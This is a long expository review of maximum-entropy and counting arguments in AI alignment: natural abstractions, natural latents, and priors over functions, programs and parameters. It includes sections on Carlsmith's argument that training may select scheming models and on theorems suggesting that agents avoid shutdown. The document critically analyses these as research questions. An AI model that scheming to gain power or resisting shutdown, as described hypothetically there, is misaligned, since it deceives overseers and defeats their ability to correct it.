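Taking exponentials gives an exponential family with p(x|θ₀) as its base measure. The Cauchy distribution from the previous section has no such finite list of curves, so its draws have no summary of fixed size.

The Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem requires that the range of possible values not depend on the parameter. Suppose n independent draws come from a uniform distribution between 0 and an unknown θ. Their joint density is θ^(−n) if θ is at least as large as the largest draw, and zero otherwise. The largest draw is therefore a sufficient statistic, and it stays a single number however large n is. But these uniform distributions do not form an exponential family, because their range depends on θ. A reader of Wentworth's post *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* pointed out that he had left out the condition that excludes this case.

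Another reader asked what "dimension" means here, since several numbers can be packed into one. Interleaving the digits of 0.25 and 0.71 gives 0.2751, from which both can be recovered. Wentworth replied that he had assumed the summary is differentiable, which rules out such tricks. Differentiability makes no sense for discrete quantities such as coin flips, but *An extension of the Pitman–Koopman Theorem* (Jeffreys, 1960) extends the result to them using a different technical condition.

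The theorem does not establish that small summaries are common. *Sufficient statistic paradox* (2020) describes a puzzle that the statistician Persi Diaconis raised: useful sufficient statistics seem to require exponential families, yet modern statistics uses far richer sets of distributions. Someone who models a tree with one of these richer distributions may have to keep all the data or accept a summary that loses relevant information.

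### Sparse networks and exceptional variables

The parts of a gear are not independent draws, since neighbouring pieces of metal push on each other. *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* extends the theorem to variables in a sparse network, where each part interacts directly with only a few others. Let Θ be whatever we want to learn about, and suppose that a summary of X with D components contains all the information X has about Θ. Wentworth concludes that

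P[X | Θ] = (1/Z) · exp(λ(Θ) · Σ fᵢ(Xᵢ, X_pa(i))) · Π P[Xᵢ | X_pa(i), Θ₀] · Π_E P[Xᵢ | X_pa(i), Θ]

The final product covers a set E of exceptional variables, which can depend on Θ in any way. The sum and the other product cover the remaining variables, which Θ affects only through the sum of local terms. The distribution of these remaining variables at the reference value Θ₀ acts as the base measure.

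An exception can arise when the summary includes a variable unchanged. For example, suppose 999 instruments have bell-curve errors of the same size and one has Cauchy errors. We can summarize all 1,000 readings with two numbers, the sum of the 999 bell-curve readings and the raw reading from the Cauchy instrument. If the variables are independent given Θ, a summary with D components allows at most D exceptions.

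In a network, an exceptional variable can make its neighbours and their children exceptional too. If no variable has more than k others in its Markov blanket, there are fewer than k²D exceptions. Wentworth considers circuits built from simple logic gates, for which k is 6. A ten-component summary (D = 10) then allows fewer than 360 exceptions, which hardly matter in a circuit with a million gates. If k were 1,000, the limit would be ten million, and every one of the million variables could be an exception. Some everyday systems have variables that affect almost everything else, as the time of day does in a city street.

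In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner gave a formal proof with only some regularity conditions left to clarify. They also extended the theorem to networks without arrows. If swapping any two variables leaves the distribution unchanged, the exceptions disappear, because an exceptional variable can be swapped with an ordinary one. Wentworth expected approximate versions of the assumptions to give an approximate exponential form, but he didn't work out how large the error could be.

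### The 2022 argument and the failed proof

Let X⁰ be the low-level state at the start of resampling, and X the state after a very long run. Let F be everything that resampling conserves, so that F(X) = F(X⁰). The argument then has three steps:

1. F is much smaller than the full state X.
2. Given X⁰, the distribution of X still factors over the original sparse network, so each part depends directly only on its parents.
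3. X⁰ can play the role of Θ, with F(X) as its small sufficient statistic, so the generalized theorem applies.

If we ignore the exceptional variables and absorb a correction into the functions, we get the formula in Wentworth's conjecture, with the conserved information as the high-level variables. This argument goes further than the one based on the Telephone Theorem because the network supplies the local terms. Wentworth acknowledged that the exceptional variables remained a problem. He also wasn't sure that the information conserved by resampling would match the information that survives over a distance when both are only approximate.

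His plan update later in 2022 mentioned a proof, but by March 2023 he had told Chan, Lang and Jenner that it was wrong. The error was in the factorization theorem, which the second step requires. He knew of no other evidence for the maxent result as stated, and he put the chance that it is false at 80 per cent. That estimate was a personal judgement, but he had more reason than anyone to be optimistic.

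His published sketch of the factorization theorem is weak where it relies on the Hammersley-Clifford theorem, which gives conditions for a distribution to factor over a network. That theorem requires every combination of values to have a positive probability, but a conserved quantity makes many combinations impossible.

A ring of six beads shows what can go wrong. Each bead is red, green or blue, no two neighbours have the same colour, and all 66 allowed arrangements are equally likely. This distribution factors over the ring so, for instance, once we know the colours of beads 1 and 4, beads 2 and 3 are independent of beads 5 and 6.

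Resampling can change a bead's colour only if its two neighbours match. Each clockwise step round the ring scores +1 if it goes from red to green, green to blue or blue to red, and −1 if it goes the other way. Changing a bead between two matching neighbours only swaps a +1 with a −1, so resampling conserves the total score.

Suppose that the total is 0 and that beads 1 and 4 are both red. Beads 2 and 3 must then be either green and blue, for a score of +3 on that side of the ring, or blue and green, for a score of −3. The same goes for beads 5 and 6. The two sides must cancel, so beads 2 and 3 determine beads 5 and 6. Conditioning on the conserved total has linked the two sides, so the distribution no longer factors over the ring.

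The example refutes exact factorization in finite systems, but not the conjecture. In a ring of 1,000 beads, fixing the total has little effect on the relation between any two distant beads. An exponential form with the scores as its local terms is then a good approximation for small parts of the ring, much as fixing the total of 1,000 dice is nearly the same as fixing its expected value.

Exact conservation also conflicts with the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, which requires the range of possible X to stay the same as X⁰ varies. If X must have the same value of F as X⁰, that range changes with X⁰, just as the range of the uniform distribution changes with θ. The argument therefore needs an approximate version of conservation from the start, and an approximate version of each theorem.

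### Where does the small summary come from?

Soares raised a different objection. He accepted the generalized theorem but thought that assuming a small summary of the data was close to assuming the conclusion. Wentworth had taken the theorem to need only a small Θ. Soares replied that a small Θ isn't enough, and Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap, which he had missed because he kept confusing a small Θ with a small summary. In the Cauchy example, Θ is a single number, the unknown centre, but the draws have no small summary.

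In the resampling argument, F summarizes both the starting state and the final state, so a small F would close the gap. But nobody has proved that F is small for realistic systems. A reader of *Abstractions as Redundant Information* observed that the post assumes such a summary exists without showing it. Soares's criticism is right about what the theorem can explain. The theorem can still be useful to someone who has found a small sufficient summary by experiment, because the exponential form would then be a real prediction.

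*KPD is a weak obstruction* questions the assumption that the draws are independent instead. It argues that without that assumption, distributions outside the exponential families can have small sufficient statistics too. The post constructs some by replacing relative entropy with other measures of how far apart two distributions are. These distributions can follow power laws, which are common in nature.

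For example, suppose an instrument's noise level varies from day to day, and θ is the typical noise level. On any one day, the readings are independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, with that day's noise level as the standard deviation. However many readings we take in a day, the sum of their squares contains all their information about θ. Yet because the noise level is uncertain, the distribution of the readings can have heavy tails and lie outside the exponential families. Wentworth's sparse-network version doesn't cover this case, because all the day's readings depend on one another when we know only θ.

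A defender of the theorem can reply that we should condition on the day's actual noise level, which makes the readings independent and restores the exponential form. So whether the form holds can depend on which high-level variable we choose. A reader commenting on *KPD is a weak obstruction* made the practical objection that people can often tell where independence and small summaries are plausible, but it is unclear how they would recognize where the alternative distributions apply. *Generalized Fisher-Darmois-Koopman-Pitman Theorem and Rao-Blackwell Type Estimators for Power-Law Distributions* (Gayen and Kumar, 2022) develops a version of the theorem for power laws, but this doesn't settle when a power law is the right model.

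### Redundancy depends on the choice of variables

Resampling erases one variable at a time, so its results depend on how we divide a system into variables. Chan, Lang and Jenner illustrate this with two particles on a line that are always on the same side of the origin. If the variables are the two positions, the side is redundant information. When we erase one position, the other still determines the side, so resampling never changes it.

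We could also describe the particles by their centre of mass and their separation. Suppose the centre of mass is equally likely to be within a metre of +10 or within a metre of −10, and the separation is independent of it and at most two metres. The particles are still always on the same side. But if we erase the centre of mass and redraw it, it is equally likely to land on either side, because the separation is unrelated to the side it was on. One redraw can therefore destroy information that would have lasted forever under the other description.

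Physicists use both descriptions, so neither is obviously wrong. Copying or merging variables causes a similar problem. If we record every variable twice, all the information in the system becomes redundant, including the motion of every atom. Wentworth wants information that many variables share and would find it by erasing several variables at once, but someone then has to decide how many to erase. Many practical problems may have one sensible division into parts, such as dividing a gear into patches of metal, but Chan, Lang and Jenner consider this speculative and note that there is no good theory for finding the right variables.

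### From minimal to natural latents

In late 2022, Wentworth started from a different requirement and proposed looking for a minimal latent. A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly, such as the unknown bias of a coin. A minimal latent is the smallest variable that makes the parts of a system independent of one another, in the sense that any other variable that does so must contain all the information the minimal latent has about the system.

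With two parts, X₁ and X₂, the information in a minimal latent must be redundant. Once we know X₁, learning X₂ tells us nothing more about X₁, so X₁ is itself a variable that makes the parts independent. A minimal latent therefore cannot contain any information about the system that is missing from X₁. The same holds for X₂, so each part must contain all the information the latent has about the system. Some systems have no minimal latent, because one exists only if the parts are independent given their redundant information.

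Wentworth and Lorell made both properties of a natural latent explicit in September 2025. A variable Λ satisfies mediation if X₁, …, Xₙ are independent given Λ, and redundancy if each Xᵢ alone determines Λ. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and the detailed states of distant chunks are independent once we know it.

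The main theorem is that any variable satisfying mediation determines any variable satisfying redundancy. To prove this in the exact case with two parts, suppose Λ satisfies mediation and Λ′ satisfies redundancy. Then Λ′ is a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂. Given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two functions are independent too. But they are always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if they are constant, so Λ′ can have only one value once Λ is known.

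It follows that two natural latents for the same parts determine each other. Wentworth and Lorell apply this to two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a model of the same observations. The result requires three assumptions:

- Alice and Bob divide the observations into the same two parts.
- They give the same probabilities to everything that might happen in those parts.
- Each agent's latent makes the two parts independent.

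Alice's latent is then a function of every latent Bob could use if and only if hers is natural. The "only if" holds because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself, so Alice's latent must be a function of each.

### How large can the errors be?

To allow for approximation, Wentworth and Lorell measure the failure of mediation by a relative entropy, ε_med. With two parts, this is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once we know Λ. They measure the failure of redundancy by ε_red, the entropy that remains in Λ′ when we know only one of the parts. Then Λ determines Λ′ to within ε_med + 2ε_red bits.

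The 10 per cent notes show how much this helps. If we split 42 of them into two batches of 21, the batches are independent given the true answer, so ε_med is zero. Either batch alone determines the answer to within about seven millionths of a bit. The answer is therefore an excellent natural latent, although resampling would eventually erase it.

In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. She considers every value of the coin's bias equally likely. Given the second batch, about 0.058 bits of uncertainty remain about the majority in the first, mainly because the coin might be nearly fair. The batches are independent given the bias, so by the theorem, at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first majority remain once the bias is known. The proof in fact supports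 a bound half as large, 0.058 bits.

The error bound grows with the number of parts, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend combining many observations into a few large groups. They also apply the idea to a chain of states over a finite number of steps. If one component of the state almost certainly survives those steps while the rest becomes thoroughly mixed, that component should be an approximate natural latent. Such a chain has the kind of plateau that critics of the Telephone Theorem had asked for.

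The bias itself is a harder case than the majority. Wentworth and Lorell describe the bias of a die as an approximate natural latent, and it does satisfy mediation, but no finite batch of rolls can determine it exactly. Suppose Carol rounds the coin's bias, so that her latent records only which tenth of the range from 0 to 1 contains it. With batches of 1,000 flips, one batch leaves about 0.3 bits of doubt about the tenth, and the batches still share about 1 bit of information once we know the tenth. With batches of 100,000, the doubt falls to 0.03 bits, but the shared information rises to about 3.9 bits because each batch now reveals where in the tenth the bias lies. More data improves redundancy but worsens mediation, so the theorem is most useful for quantities with clearly separate values.

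### What natural latents leave open

The particle example still applies because the argument assumes that Alice and Bob use the same parts. Which side of the origin the particles are on satisfies redundancy over their two positions, but not over their centre of mass and separation. Wentworth and Lorell often picture the parts as separated in space or time. This is sensible for gases and gears, but it is harder to see which parts two agents should use for the rules of chess.

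The theorem also doesn't address how easy the information is to use. Chan, Lang and Jenner had already made this criticism of the earlier results, using the example of a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If Bob's model stored the temperature of a gas in encrypted form, Alice's temperature would still be a function of Bob's variable, but nobody could carry out the translation. Two natural latents can also divide the same information differently, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer a gear's speed and temperature to weighted mixtures of the two. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained networks converge on the same divisions.

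These proofs don't use maxent. They use entropy and relative entropy only to measure error, and never maximize or minimize them to choose a distribution. The conditions don't imply an exponential form either. Suppose two distant objects each contain an exact record of a number t, along with an independent Cauchy-distributed reading centred on t. Either object determines t, and the objects are independent given t, so t is an exact natural latent. But no exponential family with a finite list of functions contains the readings' distributions for all t. Alice and Bob could therefore translate this concept perfectly without being able to store its distribution as a few functions and multipliers.

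## Uniform priors and limiting distributions in arguments about training

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem applies to concepts that two agents already have, and doesn't predict what a network will learn in training. Arguments about what a network will learn often start from a uniform prior over the possible results, which is the maximum entropy distribution when there are no constraints. Others are attempts to derive the probabilities from the training process itself, by working out the distribution it would approach if it ran forever.

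### Eight functions that fit the data

A Boolean function of three bits gives 0 or 1 for each of the eight inputs from 000 to 111, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such functions. Suppose a learner sees the right answers for five inputs. Each of the other three answers could be 0 or 1, so 2³ = 8 functions fit the data. On any unseen input, four of them give 0 and four give 1. This is true whatever the five answers were, so with a uniform prior over functions the learner can do no better than guess on unseen inputs, as with the images of apples.

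Even a tiny network behaves differently. Suppose a single unit has one weight for each of three bits, with the weights drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. The unit outputs 1 if the weights of the bits that are on add up to more than zero, and 0 otherwise. The labelled inputs are 000, 011, 101, 110 and 111, all labelled 0.

Every pair of weights must then have a negative sum, so at most one weight can be positive, and it must be the smallest in size. The chance that all three weights are negative is 1/8. The chance that a particular weight is the only positive one and also the smallest is 1/8 × 1/3 = 1/24. So half of the weight settings that fit compute the function that is always 0. A sixth compute the function that gives 1 only for 100, a sixth the function that gives 1 only for 010, and a sixth the function that gives 1 only for 001.

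| Base measure | Probability of 0 on an unseen input |
|---|---|
| Equal weight on all eight functions that fit | 1/2 |
| Equal weight on the four that this unit can compute | 3/4 |
| The bell curve over the unit's weights | 5/6 |

The unit favours 0 partly because it can't compute half of the functions, and partly because it can compute the simplest one in more ways than it can compute any other. This helps if the true rule is "always 0", but hurts if the rule is "exactly one bit is on", which gives the same five answers. A prior over weights therefore contains an assumption about the world that can be wrong.

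Larger networks have a similar bias. Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis showed this in 2018 by drawing random parameters for a network with seven yes-or-no inputs. There are 2¹²⁸ yes-or-no functions of those inputs. If all had been equally likely, almost certainly none would have come up twice, but some simple functions came up repeatedly.

### Counting an AI's possible goals

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) discusses a counting argument about goals. Carlsmith uses "schemer" to mean a model that performs well in training as a way to gain power later, for a goal that extends beyond the current training episode. If training rewards collecting gold coins, a model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well, such as wanting gold coins. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness, because any of these gives it a reason to perform well in training.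 On this argument, more of the possible high-scoring models are schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to select one.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doubts it because training might favour one class of model over another. Similarly, if we don't know whether Bob prefers Mexican or Chinese food, it is unclear how much we can infer about where he ate from the number of restaurants of each kind. Carlsmith puts more weight on a "hazy" version, which holds that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so scheming deserves substantial probability unless we have a specific reason to think training will avoid it.

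Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parody. Of the functions that fit the training data, many more fail on new data than succeed on it, so by the same reasoning, training should produce networks that fail on new data. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 solved problems. The number of functions that fit those problems has about 430 million digits. A function drawn from a uniform prior over them would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of answering any given new problem correctly, but the real network generalized.

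A network's architecture doesn't fully explain why it does well on new data. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on new data. The resulting networks fitted the training set almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new examples. Their parameters were often close to those of an ordinarily trained network that got 98.5 per cent of new examples right. The architecture therefore allowed functions that do badly on new data, but normal training avoided them.

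The parody refutes a uniform prior over functions. Carlsmith counts goals rather than functions, so it does not necessarily refute his argument. Belrose and Pope try to refute that argument too, using the philosopher Michael Huemer's proposal to assign equal probabilities only to whatever explains everything else. Goals would qualify if a network had a separate slot for its goal and a general procedure for achieving whatever was in it. Belrose and Pope instead expect networks to learn many habits tied to particular situations, and they regard "goal" as a label that people apply to the resulting behaviour.

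They may be underestimating how far a capable system can represent a goal and plan around it, as people do when they book a flight. But even if a system had a goal slot, that wouldn't justify treating all goals as equally probable, because training would fill the slot using particular data. Similarly, the weights of the single unit explain its function, but that doesn't make all weight settings equally likely after training.

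### Counting programs instead

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, objected that the parody counts functions when it should count programs. A program that draws a straight line is short, so there are a huge number of ways to add useless code to it. Suppose all programs are ten bits long and eight functions fit some data. "Copy the first bit" takes three bits, and each of the other seven functions takes nine. The remaining bits can take any value, so the simple function has 2⁷ = 128 programs and the others have two each. On any unseen input, 94 per cent of the programs that fit the data agree with the simple function, so counting programs predicts generalization.

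Whether it also predicts scheming is harder to say. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's post argued that a program with an unspecified goal is shorter than one with the goal of helpfulness, and that random leftover bits would then determine the goal, which in most such programs would be strange. But this assumes that the program already contains the machinery to pursue and hide an arbitrary goal, which also takes up space.

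Carlsmith's estimates show how much depends on the base measure. A model that already has 2⁵⁰ concepts needs about 50 bits to point to one of them as its goal. If each bit takes up one parameter, that is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model, which Carlsmith considers negligible. The reasoning needed for scheming might use 10 of the 10,000 sequential steps available to a model, or 0.1 per cent. Carlsmith therefore guesses that the disadvantage of this extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal. But if every extra bit halves a program's prior probability, 50 bits reduce it by a factor of about 10¹⁵, which could be decisive. Neither measure comes from observing how networks train.

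A count of the network's actual parameter settings would be more relevant, since training moves through those settings. Hubinger said he would be happy to use such a count, but that nobody understood parameter space well enough. Turner, a critic of the counting arguments, agreed.

### Can counting be weak evidence?

Carlsmith replied to the parody by returning to Bob. Suppose Bob played golf last week, although his city has far more cinemas than golf courses. This shows that the number of venues didn't determine what he did that day. But if the city has a thousand Chinese restaurants and only a hundred Mexican ones, it would still be odd to be sure that he didn't eat Chinese food. Similarly, the fact that networks generalize doesn't show that schemers are improbable. This is a fair reason to keep the possibility open, but it doesn't give a probability, and evidence about Bob's tastes would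 quickly outweigh it.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, uses a comparison with Bertrand's chords to argue that "a random goal" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the goal is drawn. The post still accepts counting as some evidence, but gives it less weight when the counted outcomes are less like what training changes. A commenter objected that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of drawing goals, unless it had very specific information built in. The author replied that most DNA sequences that would produce something as clever as a mouse would presumably produce no legs, yet clever animals often have legs because selection favoured them.

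I find the biological reply stronger, since training data is the kind of specific information that the commenter left out. It is unclear how much of that information carries over to new situations. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed the problem. A uniform prior over all the goals that fit the training levels would not lead us to expect the agent to run consistently to the right, or such a small change to the training levels to fix it.

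Adding levels doesn't rule out schemers, however, because a model that could plan around its own training and had a different goal would also behave well on those levels. The CoinRun agent couldn't plan in this way.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Another set of results comes from counting reward functions. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions. They consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and an optimal policy is a rule for acting that maximizes reward over time.

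A simplified game of Pac-Man, for example, can end with a ghost killing Pac-Man, with a cherry or with an apple. Any three different values, say 10, 5 and 0, can be assigned to these endings in six ways. Death has the highest value in two of them and a fruit does in the other four, so twice as many arrangements favour staying alive.

The general proof swaps rewards between states. Suppose action A leaves the agent more possible futures than action B, including a copy of B's futures with different states in the same roles. Whenever a reward function favours B, swapping the rewards of the matching states gives a reward function that favours A. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour A as favour B. Shutdown usually leaves an agent in a single state forever, so under suitable conditions most arrangements favour avoiding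 it.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state, roughly, as the average reward an agent could get from there by acting optimally. In one calculation they draw each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, which they describe as the maximum-entropy distribution. An agent stuck in one state then gets an average of 1/2 per step, and an agent that can choose the better of two states and stay there gets 2/3. Their theorem about arrangements of rewards among states doesn't require this distribution. But "most" gives every arrangement equal weight, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be likelier in practice, since designers try to specify good rewards. Going from "most reward functions" to "probably" therefore requires a prior that treats the arrangements alike.

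Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, removed the assumption that the agent is optimal. The agent only has to be retargetable, meaning that rearranging the inputs that determine its aims, such as its rewards, can change which kind of outcome it chooses. If each setting of these inputs that leads to the smaller set of outcomes has n rearrangements that lead to the larger set, then at least n times as many settings favour the larger set as the smaller one.

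Turner and Tadepalli's discussion of the game Montezuma's Revenge shows how the count depends on what the rewards apply to. The player starts with five possible actions. Suppose four lead to death and only climbing down the ladder is safe. If rewards attach to the actions themselves and the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward, four fifths of the possible arrangements of rewards lead to death. If rewards attach to later states, most arrangements make it optimal to climb down and survive. Turner and Tadepalli consider rewards for outcomes more useful in practice. This is a sensible reason for choosing the second count, but it depends on how people will build agents and doesn't follow from the theorem.

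They also speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable. DQN, an early deep learning method, explored too little to leave the first room of the game, so no choice of rewards could direct it to the other rooms. A method that explores the whole level can respond to rewards anywhere in it. That makes retargetability plausible for capable systems, but it doesn't show that people are equally likely to choose every arrangement of rewards. Turner later jokingly called the counting arguments in two of his papers irrelevant.

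### From reward functions to trained agents

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to bring training into the argument. They assume that an agent learns a goal in the form of a reward function, and consider every reward function for which its behaviour in training was optimal. They then place the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or continue, but can't reach any state it saw in training.

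An agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, while an agent that continues can return to some other states repeatedly. If the agent gives enough weight to future rewards, shutdown can be optimal only if its reward is higher than that of each of those states. Swapping shutdown's reward with that of any one of them makes continuing optimal. With nine such states, each goal that favours shutdown corresponds to nine that favour continuing, so at least 90 per cent of the goals that favour one or the other favour continuing. None of these swaps affects behaviour in training, because the agent never visited any of the states involved.

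Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the agent will probably avoid shutdown by assuming that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the training data. This is the same assumption that failed for Boolean functions. It makes the rewards of new states unrelated to what the agent learned about old ones, just as the uniform prior makes the answers on unseen inputs unrelated to the labelled ones. CoinRun is their own example of a goal that fits the training data and generalizes badly, but the agent there carried a recognizable goal into the new levels rather than behaving as if the rewards had been shuffled.

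The theorem also requires rewards that are never negative. If the agent receives a negative reward for every step it continues, as in a task with a penalty for delay, shutdown can become the best option for most arrangements. Krakovna and Kramar list these assumptions and ask for work that relaxes them.

Philosophers have examined the remaining steps. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that the theorems assume goals that are discounted sums of rewards over time, and apply to particular decision situations. It still finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for many goals, and suggests that this idea will predict behaviour better when agents have a chance of near-absolute power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) distinguishes the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. Money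 would help most people, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. Predicting catastrophe requires an even stronger claim, that agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

These criticisms don't invalidate the mathematics. An agent that plans well towards a fixed long-term outcome usually has a reason to avoid shutdown, and the theorems explain why this is true of so many different outcomes. But we can't use symmetry to determine how likely training is to produce such an agent.

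Symmetry also limits what counting can show about abstractions. The online post *Natural Abstraction* (not Chan, Lang and Jenner's review) asks which summaries are useful for many different goals. Suppose one person sees the result of a die roll and can send a single yes-or-no message to another, who must then act. "Odd or even" is the ideal message for some goals, and "three or less" for others. There are ten ways to divide the faces into two groups of three, and relabelling the faces turns any of them into any other. If all goals count equally, none of the ten has an advantage. Agents can converge on one only if the world, or the set of goals they actually have, breaks the symmetry.

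### When training would settle into a Gibbs distribution

Instead of choosing a prior over results, we could try to calculate how often training produces each one. Physics suggests a simple answer. Let θ stand for all of a network's parameters and L(θ) for its loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Suppose that the parameters drift downhill on L while random noise of constant strength T pushes them equally in every direction. If their probability density is p, the net flow of probability is

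−p∇L − T∇p

The first term is the downhill drift, and the second is the spreading caused by noise. The flow is zero everywhere if ∇log p = −∇L/T, which gives

p(θ) = exp(−L(θ)/T) / Z

This is a Boltzmann distribution, also called a Gibbs distribution, with loss in place of energy and a uniform base measure over parameters. If training approached this distribution, maximum entropy arguments about trained networks would have a physical basis, much as they do for a gas.

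Even the ideal process may have no limiting distribution. For a classifier that gets every training example right, making all the weights larger often keeps reducing the log loss. Then exp(−L/T) doesn't shrink as the weights grow, so its total over all parameter settings is infinite. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, can fix this, but it works like replacing the uniform base measure with a bell curve.

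In stochastic gradient descent, the noise comes instead from estimating the slope of the loss from a small batch of examples at each step, so it depends on how much the slope varies between examples. Suppose the loss near a minimum is ½(100x² + y²), which is a hundred times as steep in x as in y. With equal noise in both directions, the Gibbs distribution is ten times as wide in y as in x. But the noise is often larger in steeper directions. If its variance is a hundred times as large in x, the limiting distribution is equally wide in both directions. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are then equally probable, although their losses are 50 and 0.5.

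In 2017, Stephan Mandt, Matthew Hoffman and David Blei analysed training with a constant step size, assuming a bowl-shaped loss and noise that doesn't change from place to place. They found that the parameters settle into a bell-curve distribution whose shape depends on both the loss and the noise. They could then choose the step size to bring this distribution as close as possible, in relative entropy, to a Bayesian posterior. Their result describes what happens after training has settled into one valley, but not which valley it settles into.

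In 2018, Pratik Chaudhari and Stefano Soatto found that almost all the noise in stochastic gradient descent on deep networks was confined to a small fraction of directions. They showed that with such uneven noise, the algorithm minimizes an entropy term plus the average of a function that generally differs from the loss it was given. The parameters also needn't settle around a minimum. Their most likely paths looked more like loops, which a system in equilibrium wouldn't have.

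Gradient noise can disappear. If a network trained on squared error fits every example exactly, the gradient is zero on each example and therefore on every batch, so the parameters stop moving. The result then depends on where training began and which exact fit it reached first, however long training continues.

Even with ideal noise, training may be too short for the parameters to reach the Gibbs distribution. To move from one valley to another, they must cross the ridge between them, and the typical wait grows in proportion to exp(h/T), where h is the height of the ridge. If T is 0.01, a ridge of height 0.1 multiplies the wait by about 22,000 and one of height 0.3 by about 10¹³. Engineers also usually reduce the step size during training, which weakens the noise. The Gibbs distribution may therefore describe small movements within a valley fairly well but give the wrong odds of being in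 one valley rather than another. As with the infinite limits in Wentworth's theory of abstraction, we need to know how quickly the process approaches the limit before we can rely on the limit.

### How often training finds each function

In 2021, Chris Mingard and colleagues tested a less demanding idea, which doesn't assume that training reaches equilibrium. They trained many networks from random starting points, recorded how often each function appeared, and compared these frequencies with the probabilities from Bayesian sampling, which draws parameters at random and keeps only those that fit the training data. On small image and text tasks, the two agreed surprisingly well across probabilities that differed by many orders of magnitude. The choice of training method had a smaller effect. They had to approximate the Bayesian probabilities, and they identified each function only by its outputs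 on a limited set of test examples, so the agreement shows only a broad similarity.

A 2025 follow-up, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, by Mingard, Henry Rees, Valle-Pérez and Louis, varied the prior. By changing how they set the initial parameters, they moved the network from an ordered regime, where random parameters mostly give simple functions, to a chaotic one, where this preference is weaker. For Boolean functions, they accurately predicted the results of training by combining the measured prior with the errors each function makes on the data. They concluded that the preference for simple functions roughly cancels the exponential growth in the number of functions as complexity increases, and that networks generalize well when the data also has simple structure.

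This is good evidence that a prior over parameters is a much better starting point than a prior over functions, at least in small supervised tasks. But changing the scale of the initial parameters changed the prior over functions, so "a random network" doesn't specify a single prior. We also can't infer from a preference for simple functions on Boolean inputs whether an honest or a scheming language model takes up more of parameter space.

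Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives a more exact account of how parameters favour some solutions. It measures the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks in proportion to ε^c, apart from a possible logarithmic factor, where c is the learning coefficient. A small c means many nearby settings work almost equally well.

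Suppose a network has two weights, x and y, each between −1 and 1. If the loss is x² + y², only 0.008 per cent of the settings have a loss below 0.0001, and c is 1. If the network instead multiplies its input by x and then by y, and should always output zero, the loss for an input of 1 is x²y², which is zero whenever either weight is zero. About 5.6 per cent of the settings then have a loss below 0.0001, some 700 times as many, and c is 1/2.

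After n examples, the Bayesian posterior gives a region with average loss L and learning coefficient c a weight of roughly exp(−nL)·n^(−c). A simple but slightly inaccurate solution can therefore outweigh a more accurate one at first. If its loss is 0.01 higher and its learning coefficient 5 lower, it has more weight until n reaches about 4,200. So the same uniform prior over parameters can lead to different kinds of network depending on the amount of data.

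Something like this happens in training. In a 2025 study, Liam Carroll, Jesse Hoogland, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and Daniel Murfet trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences of regression problems. With a moderate variety of problems, the networks first learned a general method and later switched to a more complex one specialized for the problems in the training set. The researchers explained the switch as a changing trade-off between loss and complexity, and their estimates of the learning coefficient supported this. A prediction based on simplicity alone would have been correct only until the switch.

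But the formula still describes Bayesian updating, and using it for training treats more steps as if they were more data. In *Almost Bayesian* (2025), Max Hennick and Stijn De Baerdemacker proposed a correction that models stochastic gradient descent as a Bayesian sampler that can reach some regions of the loss landscape more easily than others. In this model, two regions with the same loss and volume can have quite different chances of containing the trained network.

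## Testing maximum entropy models on neural recordings and trained networks

A claim that a system follows a maximum entropy distribution is easier to test than a claim about what training will produce, because recordings of the system can show that it is false. Neuroscientists have tested such claims on neurons for two decades. Physics gives no reason to expect maximum entropy in a network of neurons, and the network has no obvious counterpart to energy, the quantity constrained in a gas. For these reasons, Lynn, Yu and colleagues (2023) stress in *Exactly solvable statistical physics models for large neuronal populations* that a maximum entropy model of neurons is a hypothesis that needs testing.

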